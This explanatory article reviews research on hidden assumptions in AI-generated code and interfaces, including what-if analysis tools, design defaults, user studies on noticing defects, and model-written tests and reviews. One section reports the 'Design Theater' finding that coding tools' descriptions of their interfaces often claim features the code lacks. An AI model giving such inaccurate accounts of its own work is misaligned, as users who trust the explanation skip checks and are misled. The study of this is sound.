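Mistakes in a data analysis can be harder to see, because a wrong result is still a plausible number. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, studied what-if questions, such as what would happen to sales if a company spent more on advertising. They gave 150 questions and a description of the data to each of three models: GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had one attempt to write a program that trained a predictive model and displayed the results with sliders and a chart. The researchers had already refined the prompt on other questions to keep technical errors from dominating the results.

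Claude produced no working interface in 17.3 percent of cases, GPT-5 in 20.7 percent and GPT-4o in 44.7 percent. An automated judge compared the working ones with a reference reading of each question. It checked six points:

- the part of the data to use;
- the outcome to predict;
- the inputs to change;
- any limits on the solution;
- the objective, such as reaching a target;
- the type of analysis.

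Between 35.5 and 81.9 percent of the working interfaces, depending on the model, had at least one mismatch. The low figure is consistent with 44 of Claude's 124 working interfaces, and the high figure with 68 of GPT-4o's 83. If these matches are right, Claude produced a working interface with no mismatch for 80 of its 150 questions, and GPT-4o did so for 15. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

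The model that did worst on objectives got them wrong in 77.5 percent of the cases that had one, and the model that did worst on limits got those wrong in 58.2 percent. These figures don't measure how often models make hidden assumptions, because many of the mismatches were dropped requirements. One question asked how to maximise the likelihood that customers respond to a campaign, and two of the three models optimised total spending instead. In another case, two models ignored an explicit limit on how far a recommendation could depart from a customer's profile.

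Other mismatches may be reasonable readings that differ from the reference. The two people who wrote the reference readings initially disagreed on 179 of the 405 questions in the full collection. One question asked how the probability of leaving a bank varies for customers with one or three products. This could mean comparing existing customers, or predicting what would happen if a customer's number of products changed. A model that silently picked the reading that differs from the reference made a hidden assumption, but the judge would mark a mismatch even though the reading was reasonable.

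One of GPT-5's programs contained both kinds of fault. The task was to work out how much paid views and Google impressions would have to rise to push weekly sales in a company's Division B above $950,000. It covered only weeks with fewer than 15,000 affiliate impressions (views of adverts on partner sites). GPT-5's page had a slider for each input and a heat map of predicted sales. It showed the target as unachievable, and the highest prediction it had found was $933,027.

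The researchers' own system, which writes a specification of the analysis before producing an interface, found increases that raised predicted sales to $1,253,612. If that prediction is right, a manager who relied on GPT-5's page would have given up on an achievable target.

The first fault was that GPT-5's program applied the question's 15,000 limit for affiliate impressions when it calculated the starting values, but trained the predictive model on every week in Division B. The predictions therefore reflected weeks that the question had excluded. This is a dropped requirement, because the question stated the limit.

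The second fault was in the search for a solution. The program tried a fixed list of combinations of increases, called a grid, and kept the best result. Gathani and colleagues describe the grid as far too coarse for the data. It may also have covered too small a range, since predicted sales barely changed from one end to the other. The grid was a hidden assumption because the question didn't say how far to search or in what steps, so the model had to choose, and nothing on the page showed what it had chosen.

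The two faults call for different checks. A user can find the misapplied condition by comparing the code with the question, but this won't reveal the grid, because nothing in the question corresponds to it. If the answer contains "impossible", "best" or "none found", the user should ask what range the program tried, since all of these claims depend on where it looked. We can't tell which fault caused the wrong verdict here, because the researchers' system avoided both.

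### Layout, colour and filler

People describing an interface tend to say what should be on it but not where things go. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LEGOUI*, broke 40 design prompts down into 484 requirements. Of these, 165 were for components such as buttons and cards, and only 23 were for layout. The gap is partly the researchers' doing, because they had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to include a certain number of components, interactions and style rules, but set no number for layout. Still, these prompts were 150 to 200 words long, and a one-sentence request like the teacher's leaves much more open.

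Without instructions, a model tends to produce a standard page. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 generate 400 personal homepages and 400 online shops. Within each set, the prompts differed only in the user's first name and age. The homepages all had much the same layout, a single scrolling page with a coloured header followed by sections such as "About Me".

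The colours and contents did vary with the user's name and age. Among the 120 homepages the researchers examined by hand, DeepSeek used dark blue on 29 of the 30 men's sites and 6 of the 30 women's. The ten sites with a photo gallery all belonged to older users. The prompt asked for a site that showed the user's hobbies and skills but didn't name any, so the models invented some. DeepSeek listed woodworking on all 15 of the older men's sites and knitting or crochet on all 15 of the older women's. GPT-4.1 put clothes in 19 of the shops it built for young men and in at most four of those for any other group.

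Invented content like this is one of the easier hidden assumptions to spot. It appears as a section, sentence or picture that the user supplied no information for.

Background colour is harder to notice as a choice, and it varies by model. *I-WebGenBench* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had a range of models build interactive science pages from 201 written specifications, which covered components and behaviour but generally left the styling open. GPT-5.4 gave 192 of its 199 pages a light background, compared with 107 of 183 for MiniMax-M2.7. Across all models, only 4.5 percent of pages had a sidebar.

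It is less certain how similar the results are across tools. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) gave the same 24 prompts to five tools, including Claude, ChatGPT and Bolt, and measured the distance between screenshots of the resulting pages. They conclude that the tools converge in general appearance and layout and differ more in colour. But their evidence for convergence is that the distances between pairs of tools fell within a narrow range, from 0.181 to 0.211 for layout, which shows only that every pair is about equally far apart. To know whether the tools are close together, we'd need the same measurement for pages by human designers.

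According to Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025), a model given no guidance on a landing page will almost always use the Inter typeface, a purple gradient on white and very little animation. Anthropic's explanation is that safe designs dominate the web pages in the training data, so the model is most likely to produce them.

Some people more specifically blame Tailwind, a popular toolkit for styling web pages. According to *Why Every AI-Built Website Looks the Same (Blame Tailwind's Indigo-500)*, Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, apologised in August 2025 for making the buttons in its ready-made components indigo five years earlier. Wathan was joking, as *how to avoid that 'vibe coded' look* points out, though its author thinks the joke was also true.

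Neither explanation is supported by a count, and purple isn't universal. Of the 60 GPT-4.1 homepages that Entezami and Endres examined by hand, fewer than three were purple. The researchers also watched 20 people build homepages with their own ChatGPT accounts. The three who specified no colours got blue and white, and kept them. The type of page may explain the difference. *7 Tells that a UI is AI-Generated*, a list from a design school called the Fountain Institute, traces the purple gradient to technology companies' marketing. A landing page for software would resemble that marketing more than a personal homepage does. The list's other signs of a default design include cards inside cards.

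Banning one default may just replace it with another. Anthropic noticed that Claude, when told to avoid the usual typefaces, often chose Space Grotesk. The design rules in *WebViSE* (2026), a project on website generation, address the same problem with colour. They forbid black or neon themes that the user didn't ask for, and also forbid defaulting to beige or cream instead.

The company that makes the tool can set defaults too. *Generative UI* (2026) describes how a small change to the system instructions, the text that a tool adds to every request, restyled whole pages, including the icons and pictures. So the same model can make different default choices in different tools. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude Design, as quoted in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, tell the model to avoid gradient backgrounds and overused typefaces, and to ask before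 adding sections or content.

On many pages these defaults matter little, and a user who dislikes blue will say so. They matter more when they don't suit the audience. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows models generating a minimalist layout for a Japanese site, with a justification that cites cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to favour pages dense with information. This is a single illustration in a conceptual paper, so we don't know how common such cases are.

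Colours can also carry meanings that differ between countries. On a stock chart, red usually means a falling price in the United States and a rising one in China. A user checking such a page can ask what each colour stands for and whether readers will understand it the same way.

### Sliders, timing and interaction

A slider has at least four settings to choose: its two ends, its starting position and its step size. With the browser's default step of 1, the interest rate slider on a mortgage calculator can go from 4 to 5 percent but can't stop at 4.25. The quickest check is to drag the slider to both ends and try to reach a value that someone will need.

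Timing is easy to overlook because the balloon page looks the same in a screenshot whether the ascent takes five seconds or sixty. On a booking page, a payment failure message might disappear after three seconds, before a customer looking at the keyboard has read it. In the code, timings often appear as milliseconds, such as `3000` next to `setTimeout`, or as seconds after `transition`. There is little evidence on how often models choose an unsuitable speed or range, because Imteyaz and colleagues compared still images, and Entezami and Endres looked at colours, sections, content and the amount of code.

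The evidence is better on how pages handle visitors who make a mistake or change their mind. Eight of Imteyaz and colleagues' prompts described interactive tasks, such as making a reservation. Each prompt implied two features that an interface designer would provide, such as a way to recover from errors or a sign that the page is still working, for a total of 16 per tool. ChatGPT's pages included six of them. Claude, Bolt and Vercel's v0 each included one, and Google's Firebase Studio included none.

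The prompts only implied these features, so leaving them out doesn't count as dropping a stated requirement. Some of the gaps are bugs, such as a reservation form that accepts 31 February. Others are decisions that belong to the user. A restaurant might want customers to cancel online or by phone, and leaving out the cancel button makes that decision for the user.

Dai and colleagues show a polished page by Kimi-K2.5 with a slider and toggles that didn't respond. Their specifications asked for working controls, so this is a dropped requirement rather than a hidden assumption, and a user will discover it with the first click. The hidden assumptions in a reservation page take a little more effort to find. The user has to go back a step after choosing a time, leave the phone number empty, press the confirm button twice, and try to book a table for yesterday.

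## How often users notice

Users can check in a few seconds whether a restaurant's booking page accepts past dates, but they only do so if the question occurs to them. To measure how often such questions occur to users, researchers would need to give people programs they haven't run before, whose hidden assumptions the researchers already know, and count the assumptions each person points out.

Measuring the share of assumptions that users miss requires a list of those assumptions. Users who have already run a program have seen some of its behaviour, and may have sent out a wrong report or deleted a file. The count should cover choices the request left open, such as the maximum value of the balloon slider, and not mistakes, because spotting mistakes is a different skill. Researchers would also need to record false alarms, since a user who questions every line will catch every assumption.

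No published study seems to have shown people a request and the resulting program and asked what the model had decided for them, so the evidence on noticing is indirect. The closest studies let people run the program first, plant mistakes instead of open choices, or test general understanding of the code. Researchers could run the direct test using Wu's collection of programs with listed assumptions.

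### What programmers could say about their own programs

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) checked whether what 14 programmers believed about programs they had just built matched what the code did. Six were professional engineers and the rest were students. Each added two features to a web application for managing conference papers. One feature controlled which users could see which details of a paper, and the other gave organisers a ranked list of possible reviewers. Participants used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for one feature and Aporia, a tool the researchers had built, for the other. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so differences in the results don't come from the model.

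Claude Code typically writes a plan in prose and only occasionally asks questions. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, and gives an argument for each answer. It keeps the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank and writes tests for each decision. When the programmer is satisfied with the list, an agent writes the feature. If a plan says that authors won't see reviewers' names, a programmer can easily approve it without asking whether reviewers should see the authors' names. That choice is harder to overlook when the tool asks about it directly.

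After 25 minutes with each tool, the participants described the rules their program followed, without access to the code or the application. The researchers turned each description into a grid, made a second grid from the code, and compared the two. This is the comparison for one participant, who wrote that users with no connection to a paper "can see nothing":

| Part of the paper | Administrator | Author | Reviewer | Unrelated user |
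|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Match | Match | Match | Mismatch |
| Status | Match | Match | Not mentioned | Match |
| Authors' names | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Reviewers' names | Match | Match | Not mentioned | Match |
| Reviews | Match | Match | Match | Match |

The code didn't check who was asking for the PDF, so unrelated users could open it. If the participant had told the agent to keep them out, this was a dropped requirement. The two cells that the participant didn't mention are closer to hidden assumptions. For example, the code let reviewers see who else was reviewing the paper, which some conferences wouldn't want.

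Across all participants, 12.1 percent of the rules they described after using Claude Code contradicted the code, compared with 4.7 percent after using Aporia. They described an average of 10.43 rules with Claude Code and 10.93 with Aporia. Each description therefore contained slightly more than one wrong rule on average with Claude Code, and about half as many with Aporia.

Participants also didn't mention some of the rules in the code, an average of 2.57 with Claude Code and 1.71 with Aporia. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.124). With Claude Code, participants left out roughly a fifth of the rules in their programs.

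That fifth is the closest available figure for the share of assumptions that go unnoticed, but it could be too high or too low. Participants answered from memory, so they may have forgotten to include rules they had noticed, which would make the figure too high. It could be too low for people who only read the code, because participants had been able to run the application, most often checked it by trying it out by hand, and so probably knew more about its behaviour.

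Some participants may also have seen the effect of a rule without recognising the rule as a decision. One didn't mention that the possible reviewers were listed alphabetically. The task had asked for a ranked list, and an organiser might have expected the least busy reviewers first.

Seven participants began to doubt the design they had made with Claude Code only when they had to describe it in the survey. One of them realised that the plan hadn't dealt properly with the different stages of a paper, and regretted approving it. The researchers saw no such doubts with Aporia. Writing down a program's rules from memory may therefore be an easy way to find gaps, and it works with any tool.

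Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with the other tool, and nine said it had raised points they hadn't considered. But one admitted to just clicking yes on some questions, and 11 said they didn't always look at the tests that either tool produced.

### Faults that pass the first check

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted the faults themselves, so they knew what there was to find. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent to write the solutions. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, the code failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a "silent defect". Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions stated that the checks covered only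 basic functionality.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a usable result, or 39 percent. The researchers also worked out how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
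| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from less targeted checks, such as reading the code. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't recognise it.

Nearly everyone checked something, but many of the checks couldn't have exposed the defect. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this. Testing a $30 charge followed by a $30 refund would, because the total would be $30 instead of zero. Nine of the 12 participants whose code had this defect fixed it.

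Only one of 12 participants fixed a function that merged overlapping classes held in the same room. The code used `<=` where it needed `<`, so it also merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00. Success rates ranged from 8 to 75 percent across the defects, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

The 39 percent also covers dropped requirements and mishandled edge cases, not hidden assumptions, because the task brief listed the requirements. Hidden assumptions may be harder to catch because there is no stated requirement to check them against. But many are in plain view, like the colour of a page header, while the researchers designed the defects in the study to be inconspicuous.

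Users can't tell from their own confidence whether they have missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. Time was a better indicator, at 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

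After the first three tasks, participants saw their results and learned that a program could pass the checks and still be wrong. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. The share who did any extra checking stayed at about 92 percent, so they improved by running better checks and interpreting them better. People who use generated code at work rarely get a list of the faults they missed, so 28 percent may be closer to ordinary use.

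The visible failures are of limited use as a comparison, because the paper says that participants readily identified them but gives no rate, and participants couldn't move on until the checks passed. Seeing a visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

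### When people judge an explanation

Many users can't read code and have to rely on an explanation. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested how well this works in a study of ten marketing and sales professionals. Llama-3.1-70B had written and run eight analyses of a fictional company's sales data. Participants saw a description of each method and its results, but not the code.

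Conditions were unusually favourable for spotting flaws. The researchers corrected the descriptions where they didn't match the code, warned participants on every task that the AI often makes mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three best performers. Even so, no flaw was spotted by every participant.

One question asked how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. The analysis tried only $1,000, an even cruder search than the one in GPT-5's advertising program. This was a dropped requirement, because the question gave the range. Five of the ten participants noticed.

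Another task was to maximise sales by changing factors such as advertising "within reasonable ranges". The model interpreted this as the ranges already in the data, so it didn't consider spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. None of the participants objected, although they had an accurate description of the method and didn't need to know statistics to think of spending more. This suggests that users may not question a model's interpretation of a vague phrase even when it is disclosed.

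Participants found it harder to notice what an analysis had left out than to criticise what it contained. Most missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, even though marketers know that holidays affect sales.

In a second survey, 18 people saw new analyses laid out in clear steps, some of which listed two alternatives for each step. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the analysis had tried only one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. The alternatives were often technical and may have distracted people from a simple flaw. But on half of the tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The groups are so small that even the gap between eight of nine here and five of ten in the first survey could be due to chance.

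Programmers also struggle to judge statements about code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on *assertions*, which are lines of code that state what must be true at a given point. An assertion in the balloon program might state that the temperature never exceeds 120 °C. The programmers correctly judged 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. The incorrect assertions were errors rather than open choices, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to expose a model's assumptions by having it write them as assertions.

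### Why the model's own account may not help

Outside an experiment, users may not read the explanation. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent in the Cursor code editor to fix problems in projects they had worked on before. When a response included code changes, the developers reviewed the changed lines 67 percent of the time and the explanation 31 percent of the time. They reviewed both after 23 percent of these responses, so they reviewed neither after about 25 percent.

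The developers nearly always watched the agent work, but they would have missed an assumption about two times out of three if the agent mentioned it only in its closing explanation. Three developers who had used Cursor before looked at explanations even less often, after 18 percent of such responses. The study dates from early 2025, and habits may have changed since.

Developers sound more thorough when they describe their own habits. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study in which 75 percent said they read every line of AI-generated code. But in a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved some kinds of agent action without close review.

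An explanation can also be wrong. Imteyaz and colleagues checked how accurately their five tools described the 120 interfaces the tools built. They collected every statement specific enough to verify, such as one describing a three-column grid or a dark mode. Two evaluators then gave each statement 1 point if the interface fully matched it, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 if it didn't.

The average score was 0.75. It was 0.81 for tasks focused on styling and 0.66 for tasks focused on interaction, where users are least able to check a claim at a glance. Claude had the highest overall score, 0.87, and Firebase Studio the lowest, 0.53. The researchers call the gap between claims and results "Design Theater", and conclude that tools fail to implement roughly a quarter of their stated reasoning. The score alone doesn't establish that figure, because a tool that fully implemented half of its statements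 and partly implemented the other half would also score 0.75.

A bigger limitation for studying hidden assumptions is that the score covers only what the tools mentioned. A tool that built a reservation page without a cancel button, and didn't mention cancellation, would lose no points. The score would also miss unstated choices like those in Stoisser and colleagues' two-column tasks.

Imteyaz and colleagues didn't test whether users believed the statements, but one could easily mislead. Suppose the teacher reads in the model's response that the balloon responds to buoyancy, when the code only ties its height to the slider. The teacher then has a reason not to check how the balloon's height is calculated, which matters most for the lesson.

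Asking the model for a further explanation has the same weakness. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves et al., 2025) cites studies in which some programmers checked only this way. It also cites evidence that such explanations can be wrong, even when the model has just written the code.

### Novices and experts

People who let an agent write their code also know less about it afterwards. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

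The students then took a quiz on their own code, with only a few excerpts of it to look at. Those who had used an agent made games that met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the quiz, which researchers conventionally call a large difference.

The quiz asked which functions were in the code, what certain parts were for and what would happen if they changed. It didn't ask about hidden assumptions, such as what the game does when a player clicks on an occupied square. A student could know that without remembering the name of any function. Understanding the code matters more when someone has to judge it before running it, because they can't watch the game to see what it does.

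Among students who used an agent, those who knew less about web programming produced games as accurate as those of stronger students, but did worse on the quiz. Teachers and employers therefore can't assume that whoever wrote a working program understands it.

Programming skill mattered in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment too. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. These figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The beginners were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents didn't predict success, which suggests people don't learn to catch these defects just by using the tools more.

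Careful review may help, but the evidence is weak. In Balepur and colleagues' study, seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent on the quiz, compared with 62 percent for six who accepted changes automatically by sending another prompt, but the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming.

Seeing a diagram of the project doesn't necessarily improve understanding either. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) gave eight developers a diagram that updated as the agent worked, and gave eight others only a chat window. The two groups scored about the same on understanding the project. The group with the diagram trusted the agent less, which could be useful if it made them check its work more.

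Noticing a hidden assumption often takes expertise other than programming. A physics teacher is better able than a programmer to see that a slightly warmed balloon shouldn't move, though a programmer is more likely to know that a slider without a stated range stops at 100. None of these studies compared subject experts with programmers on the same open choices. Virk and Liu's marketing professionals show that subject knowledge isn't enough if nothing prompts people to apply it.

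### Reading and running

Many users judge a program mainly by running it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' accounts, calls one common habit "run-and-see validation", which means treating a successful run as proof that the code is correct. Some of Balepur and colleagues' students said they felt no need to review the agent's changes because they could preview the website.

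This habit fits the way developers often work with agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and refined their requests as they went. They can leave many decisions open and correct the wrong choices later, as long as those choices show up while they are watching.

Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, give examples of what does and doesn't show up. They had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the app builder Lovable each create four web applications, then add to and change them over three more rounds. They compared the results with expectations they had written down beforehand, and found 23 distinct failures in applications that otherwise appeared to work. Some were much easier to run into than others:

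| What went wrong | What a user would have to do to see it |
|---|---|
| Clicking a small picture opened a different one | Click a picture |
| Dropping a card on the archive area did nothing | Drag a card there instead of using the button |
| A discount code stopped working | Apply it with a limited-edition item in the basket |
| Saved favourites turned into other pictures | Save some, reload the page and compare |
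| A task could skip from "not started" to "finished" | Try a move that an earlier instruction had forbidden |

The last of these is a dropped requirement, and most of the others are plain bugs. One of Lovable's failures is closer to a hidden assumption, because its scheduling application lost the list of speakers whenever the page reloaded. The prompt called this "my speaker list", which implies that the user would want to keep it, but a temporary list could have been fine for a demonstration. The researchers didn't test how many users would find any of these failures.

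Running a program is a good way to catch a wrong choice that appears every time, such as a slider that never gets the balloon off the ground, but it can easily miss one that matters only in unusual cases. Suppose a program ranks runners, and one race in fifty ends in a tie. An organiser who tries it on ten past races has about an 18 percent chance of including a tie. A 95 percent chance would take about 150 races, though an organiser who thinks of ties can test for them with one made-up race.

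Reading a program can prompt that thought, but no study has compared people who only read a program with people who run it, using the same hidden assumptions. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants could do both. They spent 62 percent of their time not typing when they fixed a silent defect, and 43 percent when they didn't. They may have been reading and thinking during the pauses, though the researchers couldn't confirm this. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capital letters, tested that, and found the fault.

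People can miss even a choice that is always on the screen, because they may not realise there was anything to decide. Entezami and Endres interviewed the 20 people they had watched building homepages. Thirteen recognised that the model had tailored the content to them, but none mentioned the design of the page or the structure of the code. The question was about personalisation, so they may have noticed other choices but had no reason to mention them. In the 2026 study *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, a tool showed people how a model had influenced their joint work, and one participant was surprised by how many decisions the model had made without being asked.

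Running a program can also give false reassurance. The programmer who believed that unrelated users could see nothing could have logged in as one of them, found the paper's details hidden, and concluded that the rule worked. To discover that these users could still open the PDF, the programmer would have had to request it from that account.

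## Finding hidden assumptions in finished code

A programmer who wouldn't think to request the PDF from another account can still use a language model to search the finished code for hidden assumptions. The model can write tests, review the code, write a second version of the program for comparison, or list what it assumed. But it may repeat the original assumption, since it is often the same model that wrote the code.

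Researchers can score these checks properly only on programs with a known hidden assumption. Mitsui built 40 small Python tasks for this purpose. Each request leaves one known point open and comes with two reference programs that settle it differently but should otherwise behave alike. For example, a request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius might leave open how to handle negative radii. Given a radius of −2, one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51. The request allows both, so whichever one a model writes contains a hidden assumption rather than a dropped requirement.

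### Having a model write tests

Mitsui had three models write five test suites for each request, 600 in all, and ran every suite on both reference programs. In 42.7 percent of the suites (31.0 to 49.5 percent, depending on the model), no test distinguished the two programs. A user who ran one of these suites would see it pass without learning which reading the code followed.

Such a suite can look thorough. Tests with radii of 1, 3.5 and 10 check the formula for a sphere but skip negative numbers, where the interpretations differ. In another of Mitsui's examples, a function finds the smallest number in a list, but the request doesn't say whether it may reorder the list. A test that supplies 3, 1, 2 and expects 1 will pass either way. To expose the choice, the test must also check whether the list is still 3, 1, 2 afterwards.

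The other 57.3 percent of suites had a test that could expose the choice, but such a test also has a choice built into it. If it requires an error for a radius of −2 and the code returns −33.51, the test fails and the user finds out that there was something to decide. If the tests and the code reflect the same choice, the tests pass, and the user finds out only by reading them. Mitsui didn't report how often that happened. It could be common when one model writes both, because it would tend to make the same choice in each.

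The risk grows when the model writes the tests from the finished code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for the buggy and fixed versions of 318 Java methods. One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same content, even if the program stored them in different forms. The buggy version treated them as different, and a model that was given this version wrote a test that required the wrong result.

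| What the model saw | Tests that confirmed the bug | Tests that exposed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and a description of it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Only the description | 2.69% | 4.50% |

A model was shown the buggy code and told to describe what the method was meant to do. Its descriptions helped only when Zhao and colleagues removed the code. Models that exposed more bugs when they saw fixed code also tended to confirm more bugs when they saw buggy code, so better models weren't safer.

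The study measured bugs, where the fixed version shows which tests are wrong. Hidden assumptions may be even harder to catch, because the code gives the model less reason to suspect a problem. A model that reads a balloon page whose slider stops at 100 °C can reasonably write a test that expects the slider to stop there. A description written from that page would probably mention 100 too, so it is safer to write tests from the original request than from the code or a summary of it.

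### Having a model review the work

Mitsui also tried model review on ten of the tasks, with three reviews each. Mitsui gave the model the request, the tests and the code, and asked where the code might depart from what the user intended. Only 4 of the 30 reviews named the decision that the request left open. When Mitsui asked for a review of the request instead, all 30 named it. Perhaps seeing a finished program makes one interpretation of the request look like the natural one, though the experiment didn't test why the results differed.

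The reviews of the request listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3 percent of the points concerned the one that Mitsui had planted. Users may care about some of the others too. A request for the volume of a sphere, for example, also leaves open how to round the answer and what to do if someone enters text. But at seven points per function, somebody would have to read about 70 for a program with ten functions.

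Model reviewers also reject some correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) showed five models a request with either a correct or a buggy program and asked whether the program met the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26.2 percent of the correct programs from HumanEval and 58.5 percent of those from MBPP.

Asking for more detail made some reviewers stricter without making them more accurate overall. When GPT-4o only had to answer yes or no, it rejected 26.2 percent of the correct HumanEval programs and accepted 2.4 percent of the buggy ones. When it also had to explain each rejection and propose a fix, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 73.2 percent of the correct ones. A user who accepted its fixes to correct programs would replace working code, and each replacement could contain new assumptions.

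Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these mistaken rejections by reason. In 14.1 percent, the model had added a requirement that wasn't in the request. In such cases, the model may have found a decision the request left open and settled it without asking. The scoring can't distinguish this from plain error because it treats the benchmark's solution as the only correct one. For the list of mixed values described earlier, for example, MBPP's solution returns the largest whole number. A model that rejected this solution for overlooking a larger decimal would have found a real gap in the request, but Jin and Chen's method would count the rejection as a mistake.

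To find hidden assumptions, it is therefore better to ask "What else could this request mean?" than "Does this code meet the request?"

### Generating the program again

If a request has two readings, one might expect a model to follow one reading in some attempts and the other in the rest. Several research tools rely on this to detect underspecified requests. Richter and Papadakis tested the idea with a simple clustering algorithm, where a cluster is a group of programs that behave alike:

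1. Choose a set of test inputs.
2. Have the model write a program from the request, and run it on every input.
3. Have the model write another program from the same request, and run it on the same inputs.
4. If every output matches, put the new program in the first cluster and go back to step 3. If any output differs, stop, because the model has produced two behaviours.
5. If all the programs up to a chosen limit, k, end up in one cluster, conclude that the model has only one reading.

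The request for the maximum of a mixed list, which has at least three readings, shows two ways for this to fail.

| Reading | Result for 3, 7.5, "pear", 5 | Result for 9, 2.5, "fig" |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number of any kind | 7.5 | 9 |
| Largest whole number | 5 | 9 |
| Last piece of text in alphabetical order | "pear" | "fig" |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs all followed the first reading, so they fell into one cluster and the check found nothing. The check can also miss a real difference between programs if the inputs don't expose it. If one program in ten had looked for the largest whole number, the list 9, 2.5, "fig" would still have put all ten in the same cluster. To separate them, the input has to include a decimal that is larger than every whole number.

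Richter and Papadakis ran the algorithm on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, using 378 MBPP tasks that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. With ten programs per task, the programs showed only one behaviour on 50.3 to 73.0 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of rewriting. With 25 programs per task, the range was 23.8 to 61.6 percent.

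Settling on one behaviour is harmless if it is the one the user wants, but on 23 to 55 percent of the rewritten tasks, the model settled on one that failed the original tests. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate was 23.0 percent on ambiguous tasks, 32.3 percent on incomplete ones and 49.7 percent on contradictory ones. The contradictory tasks are the weakest examples of hidden assumptions, because no program can satisfy two conflicting statements and the model has to drop one. On the ambiguous tasks, GPT-4.1-mini was consistent about half the time, and nearly half of those consistent answers were wrong.

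When the programs do differ, the difference may not involve the main misreading. Richter and Papadakis let GPT-4.1-mini ask a question whenever its programs fell into different clusters, and had a second model with access to the intended behaviour answer it. On the ambiguous tasks, one round of questions raised the pass rate from 36.4 to 46.8 percent. It also raised the share of tasks on which the programs all behaved in the same wrong way, from 23.0 to 37.3 percent. Richter and Papadakis explain that two wrong programs may differ only in an edge case. The question then concerns the edge case, and the answer removes that difference without correcting the larger misreading.

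#### How many programs are enough

Suppose a fraction ε of the programs a model would write for a request behave differently from the rest. The chance that k programs in a row all miss that other behaviour is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep this chance below some small number δ, the user needs

k = log(δ) / log(1 − ε),

rounded up. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in 1 percent of programs, set ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The formula gives −2.996 / −0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so the user needs 299 programs.

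At the same level of confidence, ten matching programs can only rule out a second behaviour that appears in more than about 26 percent of programs. With 25 matching programs, the limit is about 11 percent.

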